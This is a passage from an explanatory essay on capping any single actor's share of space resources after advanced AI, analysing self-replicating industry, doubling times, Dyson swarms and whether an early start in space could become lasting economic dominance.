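# Capping any one actor's share of space resources after advanced AI

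## Power caps and the resources beyond Earth

A power cap is a lasting limit on the share of total power, or of the resources behind it, that any one actor may hold. An actor is anything that controls resources as a single decision-maker, whether a state, a company, a group, a person or an AI system. Under a 25% cap, no actor may hold more than a quarter of whatever the cap measures, even if it acquired its share fairly. The term is not standard, and published work has mostly covered only parts of the idea, such as a ceiling on one country's stake in an AI company or a fixed allotment of votes among the members of a coalition. The common worry is that advanced AI could put one actor so far ahead that nobody could check its power again.

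Those proposals concern power on Earth, but almost all the energy and matter people could ever use is elsewhere and has no owner yet. An actor that reached it first, with machines that can build more machines, might end up with far more than everyone on Earth combined. A cap designed for Earth may do nothing to limit that actor.

### Why propose a cap

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across almost all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can strike, desert or rebel. AGI would weaken that check. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives two reasons in its overview *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*: human labour soon loses its value, and whoever can spend the most on running AI systems commands the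 most thinking ability. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that democracies, too, could well turn autocratic once they no longer need their citizens' work or military service.

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Forethought thinks superintelligence might plausibly confer one without any fighting, because superintelligent labour would quickly make up more than 99% of the economy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI might evolve into a world government. As a remedy, it proposes a coalition of democratic countries in which each member has a fixed amount of voting power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also aims to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, to lower the risk of world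 dictatorship.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a publicly traded AGI company open to investors worldwide. He suggests letting foreign governments and their citizens hold its stock up to some high limit, perhaps 20% for any single country. This is much narrower than a power cap because it limits a country's share of one firm, not what else the country can own.

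Forethought argues, with the United States and China in mind, that the leading actor has reason to agree to a cap because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The two options have the same expected size, but an actor will prefer the guaranteed share if it values the first part of an enormous fortune more than the last, as most people and probably most governments do. The argument is weaker for the actors a cap most needs to bind: those that are nearly certain of winning, and those that want resources without limit and value the last galaxy as much as the first.

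*Liberalism Forever* (2026) examines whether the standard arguments for markets and democracy survive advanced AI and the settlement of space. It concludes that they largely do, and that several grow stronger. If so, ordinary institutions could go on supplying public goods and redistributing wealth peacefully, and the case for a permanent cap would weaken. The paper also warns that some proposals for governing the long-run future sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice. It makes this criticism of proposals other than power caps, but the same concern readily applies to any body strong enough to hold every state and company below a limit forever.

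A major purpose of a cap is to prevent bad lock-in, an event after which some feature of the future becomes very hard to change, yet a permanent cap is itself a lock-in. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally lapses after 19. It considers this especially apt for questions where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as how to use space resources. A cap with a renewal date would be easier to correct, but an actor constrained by it could also more easily wait for it to expire.

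### A share is not an amount

Many proposals for limiting AI set an absolute ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would limit the scale of AI training by setting thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Forethought mentions agreements to limit how many chips or power stations are built each year. To check compliance with such a limit, an inspector needs to measure one quantity in one place and compare it with a number in a treaty.

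A limit on a share works differently because somebody must measure the world total as well as the actor's holdings. Suppose an actor holds 20 of the world's 100 units under a 25% cap. If a disaster destroys 25 units belonging to its rivals, the actor's share rises to 20/75, or about 27%, which breaks the cap even though the actor gained nothing. A 25% cap on everything that actors hold also needs at least four holders, since three could hold at most 75% without one exceeding the cap.

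The advantage of a share limit is that it stays meaningful as the economy grows. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blogger's summary of a proposed US–China agreement on AI, gives an example. If the United States grows at 150% a year and China at 100%, then after ten years the American economy is about nine times larger relative to China's than it was ((2.5/2)^10 ≈ 9.3), and the United States could easily crush its rival. China's economy would have grown about a thousandfold, but if the two countries began level, its share of their combined economy would have dropped from a half to less than a tenth. China would have stayed above an absolute floor on its income despite this decline, and a fixed ceiling on American output would have needed constant revision.

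Whether an actor exceeds a cap can depend on what the cap measures. By Bostrom's figures, the United States has about 26% of world output at market exchange rates, about 15% adjusted for purchasing power, and 4.2% of the world's people. It would exceed a 25% cap on the first measure but be well below it on the other two. An actor's share of ownership can also differ from its share of control. Bostrom imagines a company with several classes of share, which all earn profits but carry one, ten or a thousand votes each (he stresses that the numbers are only illustrative). A founder with 1% of the stock, all of it in the thousand-vote class, would comply with a cap on stock ownership yet have about 91% of the votes if everybody else held one-vote shares.

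### How much energy lies beyond Earth

Energy is a natural measure for shares of space resources, because computing, mining and manufacturing all need it and physicists know the totals well. At Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces it. Earth blocks a disc of about 1.27 × 10^14 square metres, so it intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 W. The same sunlight passes through a sphere around the Sun with a radius of 150 million kilometres and an area of about 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, so the Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10^26 W. Humanity uses roughly 600 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10^13 W.

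| Source or use of energy | Watts | Multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 1 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10^17 | about 8,500 |
| One millionth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^20 | about 19 million |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | about 19 trillion |

The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times the energy that reaches Earth. Forethought rounds this to a billion and observes that an agreement to leave unclaimed space resources alone for now would lower the limit on runaway industrial expansion by about nine orders of magnitude.

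To use much of this energy, an actor would need a Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors orbiting a star and capturing a sizeable part of its output. Capturing even a millionth of the Sun's output at Earth's distance would take collectors with about 550 times the surface area of Earth. At Mercury's distance, where sunlight is nearly seven times as strong, it would take about 80 times Earth's surface area. Nobody could launch that much equipment from the ground piece by piece. Writers who take the prospect seriously rely on machines that make more machines, particularly self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that use local material to build copies of themselves and other equipment. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a profile of the field from a careers-advice organisation, compares such a probe to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that then drops many acorns.

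### A cap that counts only Earth

Suppose a treaty caps any one actor's share of energy at 25% but counts only energy on Earth, because its drafters were thinking of power stations and oil fields. One actor holds 20%. If "energy on Earth" is read generously to mean all the sunlight the planet intercepts, that actor holds 3.4 × 10^16 W. (If it means present human use, the actor holds only 4 × 10^12 W.) The actor then sends self-replicating machines toward the Sun, and they build collectors that capture one millionth of its output.

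The actor still holds 20% of the energy on Earth and still complies with the cap. But it has added 3.8 × 10^20 W beyond Earth, which is over 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth and nearly 2,800 times what all the other actors hold together. It now holds about 99.96% of all the energy that anyone controls.

Deleting the words "on Earth" from the cap can make the problem worse. If the total includes all the energy the Sun emits, used or not, the actor holds about 0.0001% and could grow more than 200,000 times larger before reaching the cap. The same actor on the same day holds 20%, 99.96% or 0.0001%, depending on what counts toward the total.

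Collectors near the Sun give their owner power over people on Earth only once the owner turns their output into something such as computing, goods or weapons. Forethought thinks this step could be short. A country or company that grabbed unowned resources within the solar system might turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority, and so outgrow and dominate the others without needing military action. If that is right, a cap that counts only resources on Earth would fail even if everyone complied with it.

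### How the question reached AI governance

Space law is decades old, but few people had connected it with AGI until recently. 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than five people were researching space governance with the very long-run future in mind, and that their combined work amounted to perhaps no more than one full-time job. Jonas Vollmer's talk *Post AGI Space Governance* (2024), given at a workshop on space futures, was an early attempt to connect space law with AGI.

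Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) brought the issue to the attention of AI researchers. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, and they argue that once the two are comparable, a century of technological progress could happen within a decade. Their list of the resulting "grand challenges" includes races to grab resources beyond Earth, along with new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy. They also respond to the objection that a well-behaved superintelligence could solve these problems later, arguing that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people start on them beforehand. The same reasoning applies to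 a power cap, because actors have a reason to sign while they do not know which of them will win, but that reason disappears once one of them has won.

Later in 2025, Forethought suggested policies ranging from bans on owning certain quantities of space resources to rules that would apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. It also explained that little was happening because the people who could negotiate such rules think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

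In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group well known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The division of space comes up in an epilogue and a separate supplement. Alexander, who wrote some of the material, says the team took it out of the main text because they feared that policymakers in Washington would balk at a discussion of which type of auction should allocate galaxies.

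*contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply from the same month, objected that tradable claims on space would make today's inequality permanent. In August, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* expanded on a passing remark in the supplement about how to enforce interstellar property rights. Much of this is speculative, as 80,000 Hours says of its own case for the subject. But 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that probes launched in one short burst would settle most of the places anyone will ever settle, under whatever rules they carried at launch.

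A power cap on space resources raises three questions. Can a first mover outgrow the cap before others can respond? How could anyone limit shares of resources that mostly have no owner yet? Can the cap be enforced at distances where even a message from the enforcer may take years to arrive?

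## How fast self-replicating machines could build industry in space

Whether a first mover could outgrow a power cap before its rivals respond depends mainly on doubling time, the time machines in space would need to double their industrial capacity by building more machines. Nobody has yet built a factory that turns raw rock into a working copy of itself, so every estimate comes from calculation. Estimates for space industry range from about three months to two years, a gap that grows to many decades over dozens of doublings.

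### How a factory would copy itself

In the middle of the twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could copy itself. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with a tape of instructions. The machine follows the tape to build a second machine from the parts, then copies the tape, gives the copy to the new machine and switches it on. The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine can copy it without interpreting it. This answered sceptics who had argued that no machine could copy itself because it would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

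In a 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), one team designed a factory that would make its own parts from lunar soil and sunlight. It begins as a "seed" of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots leave the lander, put up a small temporary solar array, set out three radio beacons to fix their position, and level the ground. Five paving robots then spend a working year laying a circular platform 120 metres across, while other robots unpack the factory onto it.

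Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, strip soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc and tip it into hoppers. Chemical plants sort the minerals with electric fields and leach out metals with hydrofluoric acid. Solar furnaces melt basalt, iron and aluminium for casting, and lasers finish the parts that must fit closely. Robots assemble the parts, and mobile robots carry the finished machines to the edge of the disc, where the factory grows. A canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the platform supplies about 1.7 megawatts. In one working year the factory makes 100 tonnes of machinery, enough for one copy of itself.

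The team picked both the 100 tonnes and the one year as trial values. Its component estimates add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, and it called the numbers crude.

The team calculated that output could reach about a million tonnes a year after 10 working years and 4 billion tonnes after 18, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. Its table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night, so output would reach these levels 20 and 36 years after the project starts. The figures assume that every existing factory helps to build the next one. New machines then start contributing before the year is out, so capacity grows about 2.7-fold in a working year, like continuously compounded interest, instead of doubling. If each factory builds only its own copy, output after 20 calendar years is 51,200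 tonnes a year, about a twenty-fourth of the team's figure.

Other engineers of the period were more optimistic. In the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980), a workshop group proposed a 37-tonne lunar installation with a chemical plant that could process 40 times its own mass each year. The group thought the installation's machine shop could produce a second plant, a second shop and another mass driver (an electromagnetic launcher) in 90 days.

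### What Earth would still have to send

Engineers say a system has "closure" when it can make every part, generate all the energy and control all the work needed to reproduce itself. The NASA team measured closure in materials by the kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process for each kilogram of new machinery. For all three lists of ingredients it tried, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil supplied more than 90% of what the factory needed. Supplying the last few per cent raised the total to 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, and to 2,984 kilograms for one that uses 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry.

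The obvious solution is to import the parts that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which the team called "vitamin parts". In a design for a space factory hosted on the website of the National Space Society, an American advocacy group, about 90% of each finished power satellite comes from lunar material. The factory still needs 7,800 tonnes from Earth each year, made up of substances that nobody has found on the Moon and components too difficult to make in space.

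One factory could rely on imports on this scale, but an industry that keeps doubling could not. If vitamin parts (those shipped from Earth) make up 5% of the NASA factory's output, Earth would have to launch 200 million tonnes of them a year once output reached 4 billion tonnes a year. Any industry that outgrows Earth's must therefore make nearly everything itself, including its computer chips.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), four researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, propose reaching self-replication in stages in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. They start with a kit of about 7.7 tonnes that cannot copy itself. It includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanlike robots. People on Earth steer the robots on the Moon, with a round-trip signal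 delay of about 2.5 seconds.

The alloys this kit makes are so poor that the second generation of machines has to be two and a half times as heavy as the first. Later generations improve, much as industry on Earth did over the last three centuries, but with the methods already known. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them. Chips come last because the machines that make them are large, intricate and expensive to launch. By the sixth generation, the robots must also work with little supervision and learn from trial and error.

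Metzger and colleagues estimate that this would require landing between 12 and 41 tonnes over about two decades. The low end of that range produces 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots, and the high end produces as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. They then assume that the industry's energy use triples every year (doubling about every eight months), so it would pass that of the United States within 11 years.

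The model is sensitive to how fast the machines work. The 3D printers then on sale made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, and at that speed one generation might need ten years to build the next. The researchers hope to reach a kilogram an hour by printing moulds and casting metal in them. If the solar panels work for only 40% of each month instead of 70%, growth falls more than tenfold. The study leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of paying the people who steer the robots.

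### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, applied the same logic on a much larger scale. The two Oxford researchers were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. The puzzle becomes harder if a civilisation like ours could easily spread to other galaxies, so they set out to show that it could. They asked what known physics allows, without predicting that anyone would do it. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does and that machines can take over any task that can be done.

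The launches need the power of a Dyson swarm, which would be built from Mercury because the planet is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at its distance from the Sun, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre. That is enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, far thicker than a reflective film needs to be.

The construction runs as a loop: collectors send power to Mercury, the power lifts material off the planet, and the material becomes more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions about it:

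- The loop starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the mines as useful power.
- A tenth of that power throws material into space, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes on breaking chemical bonds, refining and waste.
- Each load of material takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit.
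- Half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors.

On these assumptions, the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years.

A rough calculation shows why growth is so fast. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collector catches about 9 gigawatts of sunlight, of which about 3 gigawatts becomes useful power. A tenth of that power lifts 34 kilograms of material a second, or roughly a million tonnes a year. Half of this material makes about 136 square kilometres of new collectors. A working collector therefore supplies enough material to replace itself in under three days, but the new collectors contribute nothing for five years. With that delay, the yearly growth rate g settles where g = 136 × e^(−5g). This gives a g of about 0.99 and a doubling time of a little over eight months.

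People who discuss the paper sometimes mistake the five-year delay for the doubling time. If the swarm doubles every eight months, the last four years account for about 98% of the mining, which fits the paper's timetable. If it doubled only every five years, they would account for about 43%.

Any industry that doubles steadily does most of its growing near the end, since the last doubling adds as much as everything before it. With Armstrong and Sandberg's loop, less than a ten-thousandth of Mercury would be gone ten years before the planet was fully dismantled.

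### Launching probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg then ask how long the completed swarm would have to run to send probes to every reachable galaxy. (The others recede too fast because the universe is expanding.) Fixed electromagnetic guns launch the probes, so a probe needs fuel only to slow down at its destination. Even so, the fuel can easily outweigh the cargo. The replicator, which lands and starts building, weighs only 30 grams, but a fusion rocket that can stop it from 80% of the speed of light brings the total to 15 tonnes.

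| Method of slowing down | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 t | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 t | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
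| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

(The last method relies on cosmic expansion to slow a probe over a very long journey, so it would suit only the most distant galaxies. The launch masses in the table are for the 30-gram replicator.)

The six hours in the title refer to the fusion case. The times include spare probes in case some hit dust on the way, with two per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed. The replicator's weight affects the times far more. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate 30 grams by analogy with living things, since the smallest acorns weigh only about a gram. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes, taken from a probe Freitas designed in 1980, lengthens the times from hours to centuries or millennia.

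They consider the assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest in the design. If large dust grains between galaxies were ten times as common as assumed, probes would have trouble getting beyond our Local Group. Still, sending one probe to one galaxy would take almost none of a swarm owner's resources, so departures would be hard to control with any cap.

### Why doubling time matters most

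Suppose an actor has an industry of 10^9 kilograms in space. Mercury's mass is 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms, about 3.3 × 10^14 times as much, so the industry must double about 48 times to match Mercury's mass (log₂(3.3 × 10^14) ≈ 48.2). It must double about 28 times to reach a millionth of that mass. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's design, that much material would make enough collectors to catch a millionth of the Sun's output, as the actor did in the earlier example of a cap that counts only Earth.

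| Doubling time | Origin of the figure | Years to a millionth of Mercury's mass | Years to all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A fast case, for comparison | 2.4 | 4 |
| 3 months | The 90-day copy in the Space Studies Institute review | 7 | 12 |
| 8 months | Metzger and colleagues; also the loop of Armstrong and Sandberg | 19 | 32 |
| 2 years | Freitas and Gilbreath, each factory building its own copy | 57 | 96 |
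| 5 years | A slow case, for comparison | 141 | 241 |

The starting size of the industry matters much less. Starting from NASA's 100 tonnes instead of a million adds about 13 doublings, which take 13 months in the fastest case. A head start in mass therefore saves an actor little time if its machines copy themselves quickly, though it could save decades if they copy themselves slowly.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly affect their result as long as the loop closes. That is mostly right for the efficiencies, but not for the delay before new collectors enter service. Cutting that delay from five years to one would shorten the doubling time from about eight months to about ten weeks.

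### Heat, materials and breakdowns

Waste heat is the most serious problem with the Mercury timetable. Overcoming the planet's gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, about as much as the Sun emits in 80 minutes. Armstrong and Sandberg allow another nine times that amount for refining and losses, and most of this extra energy would end up as heat, nearly all of it within four years. If Mercury had to radiate all that heat from a surface of its present size, the surface would reach about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice as hot as the Sun's. Even 1% of the heat would bring it to about 4,200 kelvin, well above the boiling point of iron. If the surface were kept at 1,000 kelvin, radiating that 1% would take about 1,200 years.

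Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core but do not model it. Their machines would have to do almost all the refining in space, beside enormous radiators, or work much more slowly, so dismantling the whole planet in 31 years is hard to believe. But removing the first millionth of Mercury over four years would release only slightly more heat than the planet receives as sunlight. Asteroids would be easier still to dismantle, because they have little gravity and a lot of surface for their mass. An actor could far exceed Earth's whole energy supply long before reaching the heat limit, so the limit does little to protect a cap.

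The Mercury model also includes the weight of the collectors but not that of the mines, refineries and launchers. If chemical plants on Mercury could process 40 times their own mass a year, as the 1980 workshop group thought possible on the Moon, the plant serving one square kilometre of collectors would weigh about 27,000 tonnes, compared with 3,900 tonnes for the collectors. Building that plant as well, with the same five-year delay, would lengthen the doubling time from eight months to about thirteen.

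Some materials are rare on the Moon. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, so a tonne of copper takes roughly 70,000 tonnes of soil. The NASA design uses aluminium wire instead, but not every element has a substitute. Plastics and many industrial chemicals depend on carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen, but the soil has only about 100 parts per million each of carbon and nitrogen and even less hydrogen. Metzger and colleagues would get these elements from ice near the lunar poles. They acknowledge that this supply is limited and want to move the industry to the asteroids as soon as possible.

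Electronics may limit growth for longer. Even the fifth generation in Metzger and colleagues' plan imports 1% of its electronics, and an industry that imports any essential part can grow only as fast as that part arrives from Earth. A chip factory needs very pure chemicals and precise optics, each with its own chain of suppliers. The chips must also survive radiation that Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field mostly block.

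Ordinary breakdowns would slow growth only moderately. If half of all copies fail, the number of factories grows by half in each cycle instead of doubling, so it takes about 1.7 cycles to double. Errors in the instructions are also manageable, since computers can compare digital copies. A design flaw that shows up only after several years is more dangerous, because every factory would have it by then.

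Critics of the short timetables object mainly to how many of these problems remain unsolved at once. Small, poorly funded and mostly separate groups work on lunar refining, long-distance power beaming and robots that build without supervision. Combining their work into one self-copying system might take a programme larger than Apollo. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will start soon, but it is weak evidence about how fast the machines would multiply once they worked.

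### What exists in 2026

Engineers have demonstrated some of the steps on a tiny scale. In 2008 and 2010, NASA researchers and their partners tested equipment for extracting oxygen from soil on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii. MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, made about 120 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. Japan's Hayabusa2 brought about 5 grams of asteroid to Earth in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought about 120 grams from another asteroid in 2023. Metzger and colleagues' starter kit would have to process 20 kilograms of soil an hour, which is more than the mass of both asteroid samples every half minute.

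Most commercial activity consists of plans. AstroForge and Karman+, which want to mine asteroids, have raised tens of millions of dollars. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a proposal to run AI chips on solar-powered satellites. Orbital computing could make launches cheaper and create demand for lunar metal, but factories on Earth would build the satellites, so the project would not test whether machines in space can make their own replacements.

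Advanced AI might close the gap faster than today's budgets suggest. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up progress less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Self-replication is probably one of these fields, because however quickly engineers design the first factory, they have to wait at least two replication times to find out whether its copy can itself make a working copy.

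## Whether a lead in space would become dominance

Suppose self-replicating machines do work in space, and one actor gets them running before anyone else. The worry is that this actor could come to dominate everyone without attacking anyone. The argument makes four claims:

- The resources beyond Earth dwarf those on it.
- An actor that starts early gets a disproportionate share of them.
- Its rivals can neither catch up nor stop it.
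- Control of the resources brings control over other people.

The claim about size holds, at least for energy. A thousandth of the Sun's output is about 2.2 million times the sunlight Earth intercepts and about 19 billion times the energy people use. Even the smaller multiple is large enough to support the argument. People sometimes say that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth, but that figure matches neither comparison. The other claims are harder to defend, and all of them are sensitive to doubling time.

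### Growth that speeds up

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the most careful version of the argument. The essay is about whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without military force. Forethought calls the essay speculative.

Under ordinary exponential growth, relative sizes never change. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. AGI could change this because a country could turn output directly into more labour, in the form of robots and AI systems, and that labour would produce more output. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought models this with a hyperbolic curve:

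Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Let k be 1, and start one country at 1.5 and another at 1. When t reaches 0.6, the smaller country has grown to 2.5 and the larger one to 15, so a lead of 1.5 to 1 has become 6 to 1. (A little later the formula gives infinite output, so real growth would have to slow at some point.)

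The same effect appears if the lead is measured in years. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same path, the gap remains 14 years even as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the other country's and over 99% of their combined total.

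Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much. Trade also complicates the model, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it went alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share because Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900. A similar rise would give the United States about 70%. But Britain took four centuries and acquired an empire, so its rise is weak evidence that a country could do the same peacefully in a decade or two. A group of allies is more likely to succeed, since the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half.

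Such a bloc would also have to do without foreign suppliers. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A government whose economy doubled every year might accept that, because it would recover the loss within two years.

One objection is that a winning coalition could itself split. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody start. Forethought doubts that this would hold a bloc back, because a common ideology might unite its members and a national government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. Even so, each member of a winning coalition has some reason to want a cap, since it might belong to the next group left behind.

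### Keeping a lead and creating one

Growth alone might not make a lead last. When the leader reaches the limits of technology, its growth stops and its rivals catch up. Those rivals also still own most of the planet. The United States, for example, covers about 2% of Earth's surface, so a lead in solar technology would not entitle it to most of Earth's sunlight.

Taking resources that nobody owns could make the lead permanent. Forethought mentions the high seas and patents as examples, but gives most weight to solar energy beyond Earth. If the United States reached 90% of world output through better technology and took 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, rivals that later built equally good machines would have only a tenth of the resources to use them on. The United States would also be well placed to take resources beyond the solar system.

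By this argument, a temporary lead would become permanent even if every country claimed space resources only in proportion to its output.

Creating dominance from a smaller share is much harder. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 99% of the Sun's energy. On the face of it, such a country should be able to take only about 60%, particularly if the others realise that losing the rest would leave them at its mercy. But an early start might bring it a disproportionate share, and it could try to calm its rivals with a binding promise to respect their sovereignty. It would give up very little by making that promise, because the territory its rivals would keep receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

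A cap has to work whether the leading country has a modest lead or already dominates the world economy. Dividing space by present economic output would prevent a modest lead from turning into near-total control, but it would also make the present ranking of countries permanent. A country that already has 60% or 90% of world output is far above a 25% cap before it launches anything, so a cap would have to limit it on Earth first.

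### What a head start is worth

In a simple model, two actors begin with identical machines that double in number every d months, and one starts L months before the other. Once both are growing, the early starter holds 2^(L/d) times as much as the other. That ratio stays constant as long as both keep doubling, and it becomes permanent if they continue until nothing is left to claim.

The table also applies the model to a 25% cap. It assumes that one of five equal actors starts early, and that each would get 20% if they all started together.

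| Doubling time | Leader's holdings against one rival's, after a one-year lead | Lead that takes the early starter past 25% | Lead that takes it to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 to 1 | 13 days | 9 months |
| 3 months | 16 to 1 | 5 weeks | 2 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 to 1 | 3 months | 6 years |
| 1 year | 2 to 1 | 5 months | 9 years |
| 2 years | 1.4 to 1 | 10 months | 17 years |

Exceeding the cap takes less than half a doubling time, while reaching 99% takes almost nine doubling times. A cap on space resources is therefore easy to break by accident, and a violation need not mean that anyone is about to take over. (Before its rivals start, the leader owns all the industry in space, so a workable cap would have to ignore very small amounts.)

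The model also tests whether shares would follow economic size. A country with 60% of world output produces 1.5 times as much as everyone else combined, an advantage equal to about 0.6 of a doubling. If machines double every year and everyone starts at the same time, the others never draw level with this country, but they could offset its advantage by starting seven months earlier. If machines double every month, 18 days would be enough. A country with only 1% of world output would need a lead of about 6.6 doublings to draw level with everyone else combined, which would take less than seven months with the fastest machines in the table and 13 years with the slowest. Existing size would decide the division only if growth were slow, everyone started together, or the parties agreed to it.

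The assumption of equal doubling times favours the early starter. Suppose the leader's machines double every eight months, and a rival starts a year later with machines that double every six. The rival catches up four years after the leader's start, when each has doubled six times, far fewer than the roughly 28 doublings needed to reach a millionth of Mercury's mass. Over 28 doublings, the rival's faster growth matters more than the leader's one-year head start. The leader keeps its advantage only if practice improves its machines at least as fast as its rivals improve theirs.

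### Why rivals might start late

Perhaps the best objection to the argument is that nobody would allow a long lead. If machines double every month, a country that waits a year gives up 12 doublings. Economies in recent history doubled roughly every 30 years, and at that rate 12 doublings would take about 360 years. Any government that understood this and had the technology would start at once, so the gap between capable rivals should be short.

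A long lead would need a special explanation. Rivals might be fighting a war, or might be unwilling to spend so much on an unproven project. The leader might also be a company that already mined asteroids, and so had factories in space and claims on the best sites before anyone thought of building a Dyson swarm. In one hypothetical case, such a company starts making solar panels for its own mines about five years before its rivals, and uses the power to mine more material. With an eight-month doubling time, that lead would make it about 180 times as large as a rival that starts with the same equipment.

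The company might also hide what it was doing. Collectors about a millimetre thick are almost invisible edge-on, and panels beside an asteroid could be mistaken for the mine's power supply. Asteroids on the far side of the Sun are hard to observe from Earth. Even a proponent of this scenario gives it only about a 20% chance of working, and doesn't expect it to work for long.

Heat would make the deception hard to keep up. A collector facing the Sun is edge-on to Earth at no more than a couple of points in its orbit, and it radiates most of the energy it absorbs as infrared. A swarm that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would radiate about as much as 350 billion asteroids a kilometre across, and infrared telescopes can already detect single asteroids of that size. Telescopes in other orbits could watch the far side of the Sun. Secrecy might lengthen a lead by months or even a few years,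 but it could not hide the whole project.

A late rival could catch up by starting with more equipment. By one rough estimate, a leader's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five, doubling about every eight months. If the leader started by spending $500 million, a rival four years behind would have to spend $40 billion to match it. Several governments could afford that, although making and launching the equipment would take time. If the collectors doubled every month, the same four-year delay would require a starting investment 280 trillion times as large as the leader's, and no rival could catch up by spending more.

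### Whether rivals could copy the leader

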